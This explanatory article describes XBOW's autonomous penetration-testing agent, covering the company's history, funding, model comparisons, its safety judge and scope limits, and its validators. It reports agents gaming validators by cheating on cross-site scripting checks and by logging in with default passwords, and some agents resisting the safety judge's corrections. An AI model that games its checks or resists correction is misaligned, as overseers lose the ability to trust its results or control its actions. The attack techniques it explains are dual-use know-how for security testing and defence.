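# XBOW's autonomous penetration-testing agent: how it works and what the company claims for it

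## What XBOW is and how it went from prototype to product

XBOW is an American company that sells automated security-testing software. Oege de Moor, who had earlier created the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, founded it in January 2024. Its product, also called XBOW, uses large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to attack web applications and report the weaknesses it can exploit. Customers run it on their own applications so that they can repair the weaknesses before criminals find them. This kind of authorised attack is called a penetration test, or pentest, and skilled humans have traditionally done it by hand.

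### The work that XBOW automates

A veterinary clinic might have a website where pet owners log in and search their animals' records. If the programmer was careless, whatever a visitor types in the search box goes straight into the command that the site sends to its database. This is a vulnerability, or security weakness. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability, in this case a search phrase worded so that the database returns every owner's password along with the records.

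The clinic could hire a penetration tester, who would probe the site, notice the search box, write the exploit and report the results. In *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, a 2024 podcast interview by Sequoia Capital, an XBOW investor, de Moor said a test typically costs about $18,000, so organisations test only once or twice a year. XBOW (2025) later cited $10,000 to $35,000 or more, and 35 to 100 days from scheduling to final report. These figures come from a company that hopes to displace the service, but its complaint about infrequent testing is understandable. If the clinic's programmer changes the site every week, a yearly test covers about one version in fifty.

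Scanners are the established form of automation. A scanner sends preset probes to a running application and flags responses that match known patterns. On the clinic's site, it might type a stray quotation mark into the search box and look for a database error in the reply. VanTyler (2026), in *The Growth of Vulnerability Management*, an article that promotes XBOW and similar products, describes most scanners as dependent on known signatures and templated checks. Such pattern-matching can report a weakness that is not real, which is called a false positive. This happens if the site shows the same error message for any odd input, including input it handles safely, and clinic staff then spend time investigating it. A scanner can also miss a real weakness, which is called a false negative. For example, if an owner can read another family's records by changing the number at the end of a web address,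 the scanner flags nothing because the reply looks like any other page.

Tests also differ in how much the tester knows. In black-box testing the tester has the address of the clinic's site, perhaps an ordinary login, and no access to the source code. In white-box testing the tester also has the source code and can read the faulty line. The clinic might also open a bug bounty, a programme that invites outsiders to report vulnerabilities, often for payment. HackerOne, the platform on which XBOW later became known, hosts such programmes for many organisations and ranks the participants on public leaderboards.

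### The founder and his colleagues

De Moor researched tools for programmers as a professor at Oxford before he founded Semmle, whose software searched source code for security flaws. GitHub bought Semmle, and de Moor started Copilot there. He told Sequoia Capital that Semmle's researchers used the product to spot potential flaws and then wrote the exploits by hand, which he found "kind of embarrassing" even at the time. XBOW was his attempt to automate writing exploits. He had expected it to take at least a year to match a mediocre human tester.

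Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from three of de Moor's colleagues. Nico Waisman, XBOW's chief information security officer, joined at the outset after working at Semmle and holding the same title at Lyft. Albert Ziegler, the head of AI, followed de Moor from the Copilot team. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt is an AI researcher at XBOW and an associate professor at New York University. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* wrongly credits him with leading XBOW, whose chief executive is de Moor.

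### From training exercises to live targets

*Introducing XBOW* (De Moor, 2024) announced the system on 15 July 2024 with test results and a waitlist. The system had solved 75 per cent of 543 exercises from security training providers such as PortSwigger and PentesterLab. Each exercise is a deliberately vulnerable web application with a clear criterion for success, usually the capture of a flag. A flag is a hard-to-guess string placed where only a successful attacker could read it, such as among a site's passwords. PortSwigger's exercises had no flags, so XBOW added them to check every result in the same way.

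The high score worried de Moor, who told Sequoia Capital he suspected that the exercises were so well known that the model was repeating answers from its training data. XBOW therefore obtained 104 new test applications. According to *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024), the company hired several pentesting firms to design them and gave the firms a list of vulnerability types to cover. On an early version of its home page, however, XBOW credited its own security experts with the design. The system solved 85 per cent of the new set, matching the best of five human testers XBOW hired for comparison.

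XBOW then released the 104 applications publicly. Waisman attributed the decision to his experience buying security products, a market he described as full of inflated claims. He asked model developers to keep the applications out of their training data and included a marker string to help them do so. A model trained after the release may still have seen the answers, so a high score on the set now means less than it did in 2024. XBOW's site dates the release to 9 November 2024, but an older index of its blog gives 11 September. The site probably swapped the day and month, which would make September correct.

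By 13 November 2024, XBOW was describing a shift from benchmarks, whose weaknesses had been planted on purpose, to real applications. It took open-source web applications from DockerHub, a public library of ready-to-run software, and had the system look for unreported vulnerabilities. The first one it wrote up was a way around the login in Scoold, a question-and-answer platform, and others followed within weeks. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* makes clear that the system had the source code in every case, so these were white-box tests.

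Open-source web applications tend to be smaller and simpler than the systems large companies run, and an outside attacker seldom has the code. XBOW wrote that the security community kept asking how the system would do against black-box targets in production, so it chose to test the system on HackerOne. The platform offered a wider range of targets than any group of early customers could, from new technology to 30-year-old systems, and the organisations under attack would judge the reports. XBOW also used the results to improve its product. It released each new capability on the platform, used the responses to cut false positives and collected records of the attacks to improve its models.

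On 24 June 2025 XBOW announced that its system led HackerOne's US leaderboard. It later claimed first place worldwide, but sources differ on the date. Waisman (2025) wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne*, a post of 18 August, that XBOW reached first place the previous week, just before the Black Hat security conference, and described this as the second-quarter ranking. XBOW's press release of November 2025 and its website in December 2026 both give June 2025, although XBOW claimed only the US position that month. The two accounts are compatible if the ranking covered April to June and the final order emerged in August.

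In the same August post, Waisman announced that XBOW would shift its focus to customers and stop trying to climb the leaderboard. He considered the company's founding question, whether an autonomous system could match a human hacker, "decisively answered". He argued that XBOW is most useful before a change to an application goes live. For the clinic, that means testing next week's version of the website while only the programmer can see it. XBOW would still use HackerOne to test experimental capabilities before they reached customers.

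The history is less orderly than this sequence of exercises, open source, bounties and customers. In 2024, de Moor was already telling Sequoia Capital about "early design partners", including a very large financial institution where he said the system had reached a password file that morning. XBOW also had paying customers before it went to HackerOne, so the August 2025 announcement changed the company's priorities rather than starting its sales.

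### Product, money and customers

De Moor (2025) declared the product generally available in *Taking the Top Hacker in the US to New Heights* on 24 June 2025, the day of the leaderboard announcement. Any company could now ask to buy it, but still had to talk to the sales team first.

XBOW aimed its next release at smaller buyers. Pentest On-Demand, launched on 13 November 2025, is a self-service test with prices from $4,000 and a full report within five business days. In a post for XBOW, de Moor again traced the idea to Semmle, where a major deal was about to close when the customer's purchasing department asked for a pentest. That meant calls, scoping and waiting while the product kept changing. A firm in that position often needs a document to show an auditor or a client as much as it needs the findings, and XBOW advertised its reports as ready for auditors and clients.

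Large customers had a different problem, the number of applications they own. *Introducing the XBOW Public API* (Siddiqui, 2026) presented a programming interface that lets a customer's own software operate XBOW without anyone clicking through a website. It went into public preview on 1 February 2026. A program can use it to start, pause or cancel a test, collect the findings and have XBOW check a repair. Siddiqui, the head of product, included a short script that blocks the release of a new version whenever XBOW has an open finding of high or critical severity. The clinic's programmer could add such a script to the steps that publish the website. Siddiqui explained that XBOW released the interface because access had become the constraint, with companies that had dozens of applications still choosing which ones to test each quarter. By the second half of 2026 XBOW was offering the interface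 from hosts in the United States, the European Union and Singapore.

Users access XBOW through a website, the XBOW Console. It tests web applications and the interfaces through which programs exchange data with them. According to XBOW's *Enterprise quick start*, an administrator first adds the application and creates a test account for XBOW to log in with. The software checks that it can reach the site, that the login works and that there is at least one domain to attack. A developer can then start a test and watch the findings arrive.

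In October 2026, an XBOW researcher working with AI agents chained three previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser into a complete attack in six days, and Google paid $250,000 for it. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that Google has fixed all three flaws. XBOW displays the attack on its home page next to the product's record, but the product doesn't test browsers, and a human took part throughout the work.

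Investors have financed XBOW's rapid growth. Sequoia Capital led a first round of $20 million in July 2024. (De Moor's *Sequoia Capital leads $20M seed round in XBOW* is now dated July 2023, six months before the company existed, but the older blog index has the right year.) The venture firm Altimeter led a $75 million round in June 2025, when de Moor gave the total as $117 million. That total implies that a round in between, led jointly by Sequoia and the investor Nat Friedman, raised about $22 million. On 18 March 2026 XBOW (2026) announced $120 million from a group led by DFJ Growth and Northzone, at a valuation above $1 billion. A further $35 million followed on 6 May. These amounts total $272 million, consistent with the figure of more than $270 million in SecurityWeek's *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $35 Million*.

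In its May announcement, XBOW (2026) also reported more than 100 customers and more than 250 employees. Some of the new investors, including Samsung, were already customers, so they had a stake in the product's success when they praised it in the same announcement. XBOW claimed "200+" security teams on its home page in November 2026, but another page on its site still listed "150+" in December. XBOW does not explain the difference, and one customer may have several security teams, so the May customer count is the most reliable figure available.

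### What XBOW keeps to itself

XBOW has published much more about what its system finds than about how the company built it. The code is closed, and in an early FAQ XBOW called the technology its main asset and declined to give details. XBOW has released transcripts of the system working on exercises, with the model's reasoning and command output unedited, but it removed the prompts, which are the model's standing instructions for carrying out an attack. The company also held thousands of test exercises, which it used to measure and improve the system. Of those it wrote or commissioned, it has released 104. Outsiders can therefore run a rival tool on the public set but cannot repeat XBOW's internal measurements.

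XBOW runs only in the cloud, under the company's control, so no one can take a copy away to examine it. De Moor defended this to Sequoia Capital as a safety measure, because it lets the company demand proof that a customer owns the target. Running only in the cloud also protects the company's trade secrets.

The AI Agent Index's *XBOW*, an entry in a 2024 catalogue of AI agents on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website, is often cited for how little XBOW discloses. The entry lists closed code, unknown models, no documentation, no integrations with other software and no public launch. The last three are out of date. The product has been on sale since June 2025, a programming interface connects it to other systems, and XBOW's public *Guidance* pages explain how to choose a target, upload source code and interpret results. The entry also describes a system that works from source code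 on a local machine, which fits some of the 2024 demonstrations. Today's product attacks a running application, and source code is optional.

The entry is less outdated on the agent's inner workings. The code remains closed, and the public documentation is a customer manual that doesn't describe the agents' prompts. XBOW has named some of the models in its research posts, including an August 2025 post about OpenAI's GPT-5, but in its current product description the company says only that the system sends each task to whichever model ranks best for it in its tests, and that the choice changes every few months.

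## How the attacking agents work and what restrains them

XBOW calls one complete test of an application an assessment. The customer starts it by supplying the application's address and usually a test account. Any other information is optional. According to XBOW's *Introducing Assessment Guidance*, lists of endpoints go to the agents that map the application, priorities to the coordinator, hints about likely weaknesses to the attacking agents, and canaries to the validators. An endpoint is an address at which an application accepts requests, such as the one behind the veterinary clinic's animal search. One customer supplied a specification with 148 endpoints, so XBOW began that assessment with all of them on its map.

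XBOW also explores the application, unless the customer limits testing to the listed endpoints. It records the pages, login methods and parameters (values a visitor can send, such as a search phrase). The company reports that in one case the agent mapped 530 endpoints, when the customer's team had expected 15 to 30.

The coordinator then decides what to test, where and in what order. It splits the assessment into hundreds of small tasks and gives each to a solver agent, which must demonstrate one kind of weakness in one part of the application. On the clinic's site, one solver might try to make the search box reveal passwords while another tries to upload a program through the form meant for pet photographs. *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026) describes thousands of short-lived agents working under a coordinator that runs throughout. When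 a solver reports success, the finding goes to a validator, which separately checks that the weakness can be exploited.

XBOW has published little about how the coordinator ranks tasks. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) compares the coordinator to the experienced manager of a testing team, who tracks what the team knows about the target and makes sure the team covers all of it.

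### The solver's loop

*Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) gives the fullest account of a solver. The language model chooses an action, which can be a terminal command, a short Python program or a call to one of XBOW's attack tools. The surrounding software checks the action and runs it if it passes. The model reads the result and chooses the next action. At the clinic's search box, a solver might send an ordinary search, add a stray quotation mark, learn from the error message which database the site uses, and then write a search phrase to suit that database.

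Human testers do much of this work with a browser and Burp Suite, a program for intercepting and altering web traffic. Both are hard for language models to operate, according to de Moor and Ziegler, so XBOW built its own tools with input and output that suit a model.

In the 2025 design, a solver stopped after 80 actions if it had not succeeded, and a new one could start on the same task with an empty record. Some solvers would have succeeded with more time, but Ziegler explains that a fresh start was a better use of resources because a long-running solver keeps every misunderstanding it has picked up. If it wrongly concludes at action 12 that the clinic's site filters out quotation marks, it may spend the next 68 actions working around a filter that doesn't exist. He compares the task to prospecting, in which most holes are empty and the digger has to be willing to move.

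Eighty actions are enough for a long attack. In one example from Ziegler, XBOW started from a minor flaw that let it make a server fetch any address it chose. Over 48 steps, it used the server's image-processing software to turn a private file into the pixel values of a picture one pixel high, then rebuilt the file from the picture byte by byte. Ziegler writes that each step was simple but combining them was difficult.

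### Model alloys

In spring 2025 XBOW found that a solver did better when it switched between two language models, an arrangement XBOW calls a model alloy. For each action the software picks one of the models at random and shows it the whole conversation so far. Neither model is told about the other, and each treats the other's messages as its own. An alloy makes the same total number of model calls as a solver with one model.

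Ziegler tested the idea on challenges that XBOW had drawn from open-source applications, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He ran two solvers on each challenge and counted a success if either solved it.

| First run | Second run | Challenges solved by at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.5 | 46.4% |
| Sonnet 4.0 | Sonnet 4.0 | 57.5% |
| Sonnet 4.0 | Gemini 2.5 | 57.2% |
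| Alloy of both | Alloy of both | 68.8% |

Running Sonnet once and Gemini once was no better than running Sonnet twice, but mixing the two models within each run, as an "alloy", added more than 11 percentage points. Ziegler's explanation is that a hard challenge may need five good ideas, three that Sonnet produces easily and two that Gemini produces easily. Either model alone would get stuck, however many times it was run, but an alloy could produce all five in one conversation.

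Another of Ziegler's results suggests that the gain doesn't come simply from switching models to get a solver off a bad line of reasoning. When he mixed Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0, or Sonnet with the smaller Haiku, the alloy scored only the average of its two models, because models from one provider were too alike for the combination to help.

These figures are higher than the success rate of a single run, which XBOW put at 55 per cent for the Sonnet and Gemini alloy. If failures were random, two such runs would together solve about 80 per cent of the challenges. The actual figure was 68.8 per cent, which means the alloy failed some challenges repeatedly, so adding runs brings diminishing returns.

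Alloys also fail when one model is far weaker than the other, because the weaker model can reduce the pair's performance. They add little to tasks that need steady progress rather than an occasional bright idea. They can also raise costs when prompts are very long, because providers charge less for text their model has recently processed, and an alloy's user has to pay for that initial processing twice, once for each model.

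On 15 August 2025 de Moor and Ziegler reported that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone in the same software, solved 79 per cent of XBOW's internal benchmark, against the alloy's 55 per cent. It needed a median of 17 actions to write an exploit, down from 24. XBOW still uses the word "alloy", but in *Grok 4.5 Is Powerful. The System Around It Makes It Safe*, Ziegler and Knorps apply it to all the company's models and the software that divides work among them.

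### How XBOW chooses models now

XBOW compares models on open-source applications, each kept at a version with a real vulnerability that XBOW once found. The main measure is the miss rate, the share of known vulnerabilities that the system fails to find. Ziegler (*GPT-5.5*, April 2026) reported miss rates of 40 per cent for GPT-5, 18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 without the source code did better than GPT-5 with it.

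XBOW's ranking of models depends on what it holds constant. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 looked worse than Opus 4.6 when both had the same number of actions. In *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals*, Ziegler (2026) attributed this to Opus 4.7 taking small, precise steps where Opus 4.6 wrote long scripts that tried several things at once. When he gave both models the same amount of text to process and produce, Opus 4.7 did better. XBOW then began experimenting with a prompt that told the model its actions were limited and encouraged it to be more ambitious.

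Logging in requires different skills, including clicking the right small button on a page. Opus 4.6 clicked the correct spot in only 54.5 per cent of XBOW's 200 test cases, so XBOW didn't use it for logins. Opus 4.7 did so in 98.5 per cent. According to XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle*, mapping a target, writing exploits and validating them each work best with a different model.

Price matters too, because XBOW runs so many agents. In the same comparison, xAI's Grok 4.5 eventually solved about 93 per cent of the benchmark, and at budgets between roughly $1 and $10 it scored higher than any other model tested. GPT-5.5 did slightly better with no spending limit. A cheaper model may therefore find more than an expensive one, because XBOW can afford to run it for longer.

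XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) covers the main models the company tested up to July. By December, XBOW's *AI Evaluation*, an index of its posts, also listed a comparison of Grok 4.7 with Grok 4.6, but nothing on Claude Fable, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The index is incomplete, since it omits the Grok 4.5 posts, so XBOW may have tested the newer models, or even be using them, without listing the results there.

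### Mythos Preview and the case for surrounding software

XBOW's most detailed test of a single model was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had invited XBOW to assess the model before release, and XBOW assigned ten experts. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 12 May 2026) reports that XBOW missed 42 per cent fewer vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview in its solvers than with Opus 4.6, and 55 per cent fewer when both models could read the source code.

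Ziegler called this a significant step up over every existing model. It is unclear from XBOW's figures whether Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5. XBOW (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.5 had 44 per cent fewer misses than the same Opus 4.6. But The Decoder read XBOW's May chart as showing a clear lead for Mythos Preview, with about 11 successes per miss against 7.5 for GPT-5.5, or miss rates of about 8 and 12 per cent. Mythos Preview was also planned to cost five times as much as an Opus model, and Ziegler found that a cheaper model with more time was often better value.

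He then took away either the source code or access to the running site. Performance fell more without the site, even though every vulnerability in the set was visible in the code. He concluded that a model is "a brain without a body" and that XBOW supplies the body. The scoring favours this conclusion, because a case counted as solved only if the system produced a working exploit. A model that can't reach the site can't test its exploit, so it may find the faulty line and still fail. The test is evidence that trying attacks on a live target helps, but software other than XBOW can also let a model do this.

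In *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, Ciccone (2026) makes a broader case for XBOW. She argues that models stop too soon, often after one promising result, which suits an attacker who needs only one way in but not a defender who needs to know about all of them. She adds that a single long-running agent accumulates false assumptions and that undirected agents duplicate work, which is why XBOW uses a coordinator and short-lived solvers. Ziegler, however, has complained that models persist too long on a hopeless path, and praised GPT-5.5 for doing so half as often as earlier GPT models. Both can be true, since an agent may keep trying one attack while neglecting the rest of the site, and a coordinator would help with either problem.

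XBOW sells the surrounding software, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that models need it. Ziegler's Mythos post ends by inviting readers to ask for a demonstration. XBOW's best evidence is that GPT-5 did no better at hacking than the older o3 in OpenAI's tests, but roughly doubled the number of live targets that XBOW's agents broke into in XBOW's own tests. But the two companies used different tests. XBOW's comparisons mostly keep its software fixed and change the model, so the improvement from 55 to 79 per cent measures what a better model adds. XBOW has not published a comparison of one model on the same targets with and without its software, which would measure what the software adds.

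Scaffolding, the structure and guidance a user gives a model, may also become less valuable as models improve, if it makes up for their weaknesses. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model matched GPT-5.5 and Mythos but needed more scaffolding. Ziegler told CyberScoop, in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, that half a year earlier an open-source model would have lost track during a long task of this kind, but that cheap models could now handle one.

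OpenAI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra strengthen the objection. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes how OpenAI ran the model through Codex, its general programming tool, with source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents. The model found previously unknown flaws in a browser, built a working attack from them in 29 hours, and adapted it to the official release in another 12. Human experts could not suggest ideas, but they did supervise safety and check the findings, two of the jobs that XBOW claims to automate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

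These results weaken the claim that a strong model needs specialised software to find vulnerabilities, but they do little to weaken XBOW's argument about checking and restraint. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security vendors got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and separated real weaknesses from noise. A company that wants to do without those researchers needs another way to guide the models and check their findings.

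### What restrains the agents

An agent that attacks a real website can damage it. A solver could prove that the clinic's search box is unsafe by deleting the table of appointments. In its prompts, XBOW tells agents to avoid destructive actions and to use demonstrations known to be harmless. XBOW gives the example of a command that makes the database pause before replying. If the reply is late by the right amount, this shows that the attacker can control the database, without deleting any appointments.

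Ziegler and Knorps write that XBOW never trusts a language model to obey such instructions. A second model, which XBOW calls a safety judge or guardian, therefore checks each command before it runs. It looks for destructive operations, changes to accounts, attacks outside the agreed scope and several other risks. Program code also compares the command with fixed rules and blocks known dangerous patterns. If a command is rejected, the agent receives the reason and can make another plan. If the agent keeps proposing unacceptable commands, XBOW shuts it down.

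This arrangement lets XBOW use models that it would not trust alone. Ziegler and Knorps found that the safety system blocked agents running on Grok 4.5 at least as often as those on several other models, but almost never had to shut them down because they usually accepted the correction. Agents on some other models were blocked less often but resisted correction more. The post gives no rates for these comparisons.

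The judge makes mistakes. In the Mythos evaluation, Ziegler asked models whether scripts were safe to run against a target. Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, agreed with XBOW's experts in 90.1 per cent of cases, Opus 4.6 in 81.2 per cent and Mythos Preview in 77.8 per cent. XBOW had deliberately chosen borderline cases, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower. It had also tuned the prompts for Haiku, which makes the comparison with the other two models unfair. Ziegler thinks Mythos Preview should be compared with Opus 4.6 instead. He found that Mythos Preview tended to apply the rules literally, while Opus 4.6 followed their intent, which means that some of Mythos Preview's errors would have let through commands that the experts wanted to stop. He doesn't say how many errors allowed dangerous commands and how many blocked harmless ones.

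So Ziegler's claim elsewhere that XBOW runs only actions it can verify as safe is too strong, at least for the judge. The other restraints matter because they don't depend on a model's assessment of a command.

One restraint on the agents is scope. Before the attack, XBOW lists the domains the application uses and marks each as open to attack, open to visits only, or blocked. For example, a clinic's own site would be open to attack, while the site of the company that handles its card payments would be open to visits only. According to Ziegler, XBOW enforces these limits at the network level. The customer can also protect single addresses. "Auth-only" lets agents use an address to log in but not attack it, and "Blocked" keeps them away from it. Neither setting can change once the assessment has started.

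XBOW fills in some of these protections itself. According to its *Protected URLs*, they mainly cover logins, passwords, sessions and accounts, where an attack could interrupt the test. The patterns would catch an address ending in "delete-account" but not one ending in "delete-appointment". XBOW advises customers to identify and block payments and irreversible business operations themselves. Mentioning such an area in the written priorities isn't enough, because XBOW applies exclusions written there only on a best-effort basis and warns that agents may still reach the area by another path.

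Customers can limit the testing hours and the request rate, and XBOW recommends starting with a limit of 250 requests per second. The system also monitors the target site and slows down if the site struggles. It pauses if the site becomes unavailable and resumes once it confirms that the site has recovered.

After XBOW finds a significant weakness, an "impact agent" can investigate how much harm an attacker could do with it. A separate setting controls how far this investigation goes. "Off" stops at the initial detection. "Moderate" allows a limited demonstration and is the recommended default for most live sites. "Deep" lets the agent use captured passwords on other services and move into neighbouring systems, and XBOW tells customers to choose it only with explicit authorisation.

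XBOW promises on its product page that its checks prove a weakness "without modifying data or disrupting systems". But it warns in its documentation that a test uses an application's real functions and "can trigger real consequences". The documentation is the better guide for the clinic, which should give XBOW an ordinary user's account and block any action the clinic couldn't undo.

### Targets and logins

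XBOW tests web applications and their programming interfaces (APIs). In March 2026, *Choosing a target to test* excluded any API without an interactive web application. XBOW's current product page lists "web applications and APIs" without that condition, so a customer with only an API would need to ask XBOW whether it qualifies. The application must work with Chrome-based browsers. XBOW's *Target types* also excludes systems that XBOW cannot reach from the internet, such as those on a private company network that blocks it.

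Agents can log in with a username and password, a GitHub or Microsoft account, a link sent by email, a fixed access key or a company-wide login service such as Okta. They can also enter one-time codes from email or an authenticator app. According to XBOW's *Authentication methods*, they can't handle Google accounts, CAPTCHAs or codes sent by text message. XBOW also can't register its own account, so it needs one that is ready to use.

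If a site uses a second login step that XBOW does not support, XBOW's *Define authentication for testing* recommends turning that step off during the test. XBOW also asks customers to let its traffic through their web application firewall, which filters out hostile requests. A finding may therefore describe a weakness that the site's usual defences would make harder to reach.

XBOW is also limited to what its test account can open. To check whether one pet owner can read another's records, a customer can add up to four more accounts. XBOW attacks from the first account and uses the others to learn what each kind of user should be able to see. According to the current documentation, this kind of test is still in public preview, so it is off by default.

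## How validators check that a finding is real

A solver may be wrong when it reports a successful attack, so XBOW sends its claim to a validator. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Dolan-Gavitt explained why XBOW doesn't simply ask a language model whether the claim is true.

### Why rare weaknesses produce false alarms

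Dolan-Gavitt starts with the example of a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 have it and the test detects 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999 people. Only 99 of the 10,098 positive results, or about 1 per cent, are correct.

Vulnerabilities are rare too. An application may have hundreds of pages and forms, and an attacker can try dozens of kinds of weakness on each, but nearly all of these combinations are safe. Suppose one combination in 10,000 is vulnerable and XBOW wants nine in ten of its reports to be correct. It can then raise only one false alarm for every nine real findings. Since nine vulnerabilities occur in about 90,000 combinations, its test can wrongly flag at most one safe combination in roughly 90,000.

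The one in 10,000 figure comes from the medical example and isn't a measurement of web applications. The argument also assumes that the test examines every case. A validator examines only what a solver has already claimed, and a larger share of those claims should be real. If 200 of 1,000 claims are real, a validator that is right 99 per cent of the time passes 198 real findings and 8 false ones, so 96 per cent of its reports are correct. That result holds only if the validator is as accurate on these claims as on any others. It may not be, because one language model has already misjudged the false claims that reach it, and a second may misread the same misleading page.

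A model can still be wrong about a vulnerability when it can run commands to check it. Dolan-Gavitt showed an agent that tried to confirm a weakness by reading a server's password file, but a misplaced quotation mark made it read the one on its own machine instead. According to NYU Tandon, he said he hoped he had given good reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

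XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* argues that a smarter model would not help, because even a perfect reasoner has no direct access to what happened on the target. That is too strong, since an agent that can send requests and time the replies does observe the target, although it can misread what it observes. Dolan-Gavitt was more cautious, saying that XBOW's approach might change and noting that models from Google and OpenAI had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by checking their own work.

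### Canaries and replayed evidence

XBOW asks the agent for evidence and uses ordinary program code to check whether the evidence is good enough. XBOW calls this deterministic validation, and it takes two main forms.

One uses a canary, a secret string that XBOW or the customer plants in the target. The flags in XBOW's early exercises were canaries. To test whether an agent can read files or run commands on the server, the string goes in a file outside the folders that the website serves. For SQL injection, the attack on the clinic's search box, it goes in the database. For server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the site's server fetch an address the attacker chooses, it goes on a second server that only the internal network can reach. If the agent returns the string, the attack usually worked.

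XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens* explains that the company withholds the canary string from its agents, so they can't pass the check by copying it from their instructions. The coordinator receives only the string's location and its SHA-256 hash, which is easy to compute from the string but impractical to reverse. XBOW then hashes whatever the agents find and compares the two hashes.

In the other form, the agent supplies an attack that XBOW's code can repeat, and the code measures the effect, so nothing has to be planted in the target. For the clinic's search box, XBOW asks the agent for two requests, one that makes the database wait one second and another that makes it wait five. The code then sends both. If the site normally replies in 0.3 seconds, the replies should take about 1.3 and 5.3 seconds. A busy server could delay one reply by chance, but it is much less likely to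 produce the expected four-second difference between the two.

XBOW used this kind of timing test on Z-Push, an open-source program that synchronises email with phones. An agent identified possible SQL injection because the login behaved oddly. XBOW compared delayed requests with harmless ones and reported the weakness only when the delays were consistent.

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's script in another visitor's browser. The agent gives the validator a web address and, if the page needs a login, the browser state for that login. The validator opens the address in an automated browser and waits for a pop-up containing a particular message. It also checks that the pop-up came from the target's site, because a script running on another site doesn't show that the target is vulnerable.

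Some checks need more steps. Many sites keep copies of pages in a cache so that they can serve them faster. In cache poisoning, an attacker sends a request with an odd value that makes the site return an error, and the cache then serves that error to everyone else. XBOW's validator does the following:

1. It sends the ordinary request ten times to learn what a normal reply looks like, and ignores replies that vary.
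2. It adds the odd value and checks that the site returns an error.
3. It requests the page again without the odd value and checks that the error is still there.

It gives each test a random label so that the cache stores the error separately and real visitors don't receive it.

These checks work well with language models because the agent can adapt the attack while the test of success stays the same. If the clinic's site expects searches in an unusual encoding, the agent can work that out and encode its request, and the timing code doesn't need to handle the encoding.

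### Strict checks, lenient checks and cheating

A validator's designer has to choose between false positives and missed vulnerabilities. Dolan-Gavitt's example is a weakness that lets an attacker read any file on a server. A lenient validator requires only one request that returns the server's standard list of user accounts, so it might accept a page that displays a sample of such a list. A strict validator requires a short program that takes any file name and returns that file from the server, so that XBOW can choose which file to request. This is harder to fake, but if an agent finds a real weakness and can't write a program that works for every file, XBOW would report nothing.

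Agents also passed validators without finding a vulnerability. Dolan-Gavitt described three cases, all involving cross-site scripting. In one, XBOW had forgotten to check what kind of address the agent supplied, so an agent submitted a script as the address, and the browser ran it regardless of whether the target was vulnerable. In another, XBOW had turned off a browser protection that keeps different websites apart, and an agent passed by rewriting the browser's history. In the third, XBOW had accepted a message in the browser's log as an alternative to a pop-up, because some firewalls block pop-ups, and an agent exploited that too.

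Dolan-Gavitt says the agent cheats because cheating is easier than finding a new vulnerability. Deterministic code gives the same answer every time, but that answer can be wrong if whoever wrote the code overlooked a shortcut.

Canaries resist this kind of cheating because the agent has to produce a specific string that it can't predict. A standard random identifier has 122 random bits, or about five trillion trillion trillion possible values. The string also has to stay secret, so XBOW tells customers to keep it out of logs, error messages and any source code they upload, and to replace it after each assessment. One of XBOW's own examples is a weaker canary, the administrator's email address "admin-2@example.com", which an agent could guess if it had seen "admin-1".

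A canary also proves only that the agent reached the string. Before planting canaries in open-source applications, XBOW had to change the applications' default passwords, because otherwise many agents "solved" the task by logging in as the administrator.

### The Docker Hub campaign

These validators let XBOW search open-source software on a scale that would have been impractical if people had to check every claim. The company started with about 25 million entries on Docker Hub, the public software library it had turned to in 2024. It ranked them by popularity, size and date of last update, and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether each entry looked like a mature web application worth attacking.

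XBOW planted canaries in the applications it chose and attacked each application 100 times with each type of attack: reading files or running commands, cross-site scripting, server-side request forgery and, if the application used a database, SQL injection. XBOW gave its agents the application's files, including its source code, because they found more vulnerabilities that way.

One success was in Apache Druid, a database for analysing large amounts of data. Druid built some internal addresses by joining text from the user to other text. An agent chose its text so that Druid would fetch the canary from the hidden server, and Druid did. The weakness is now listed as CVE-2025-27888 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

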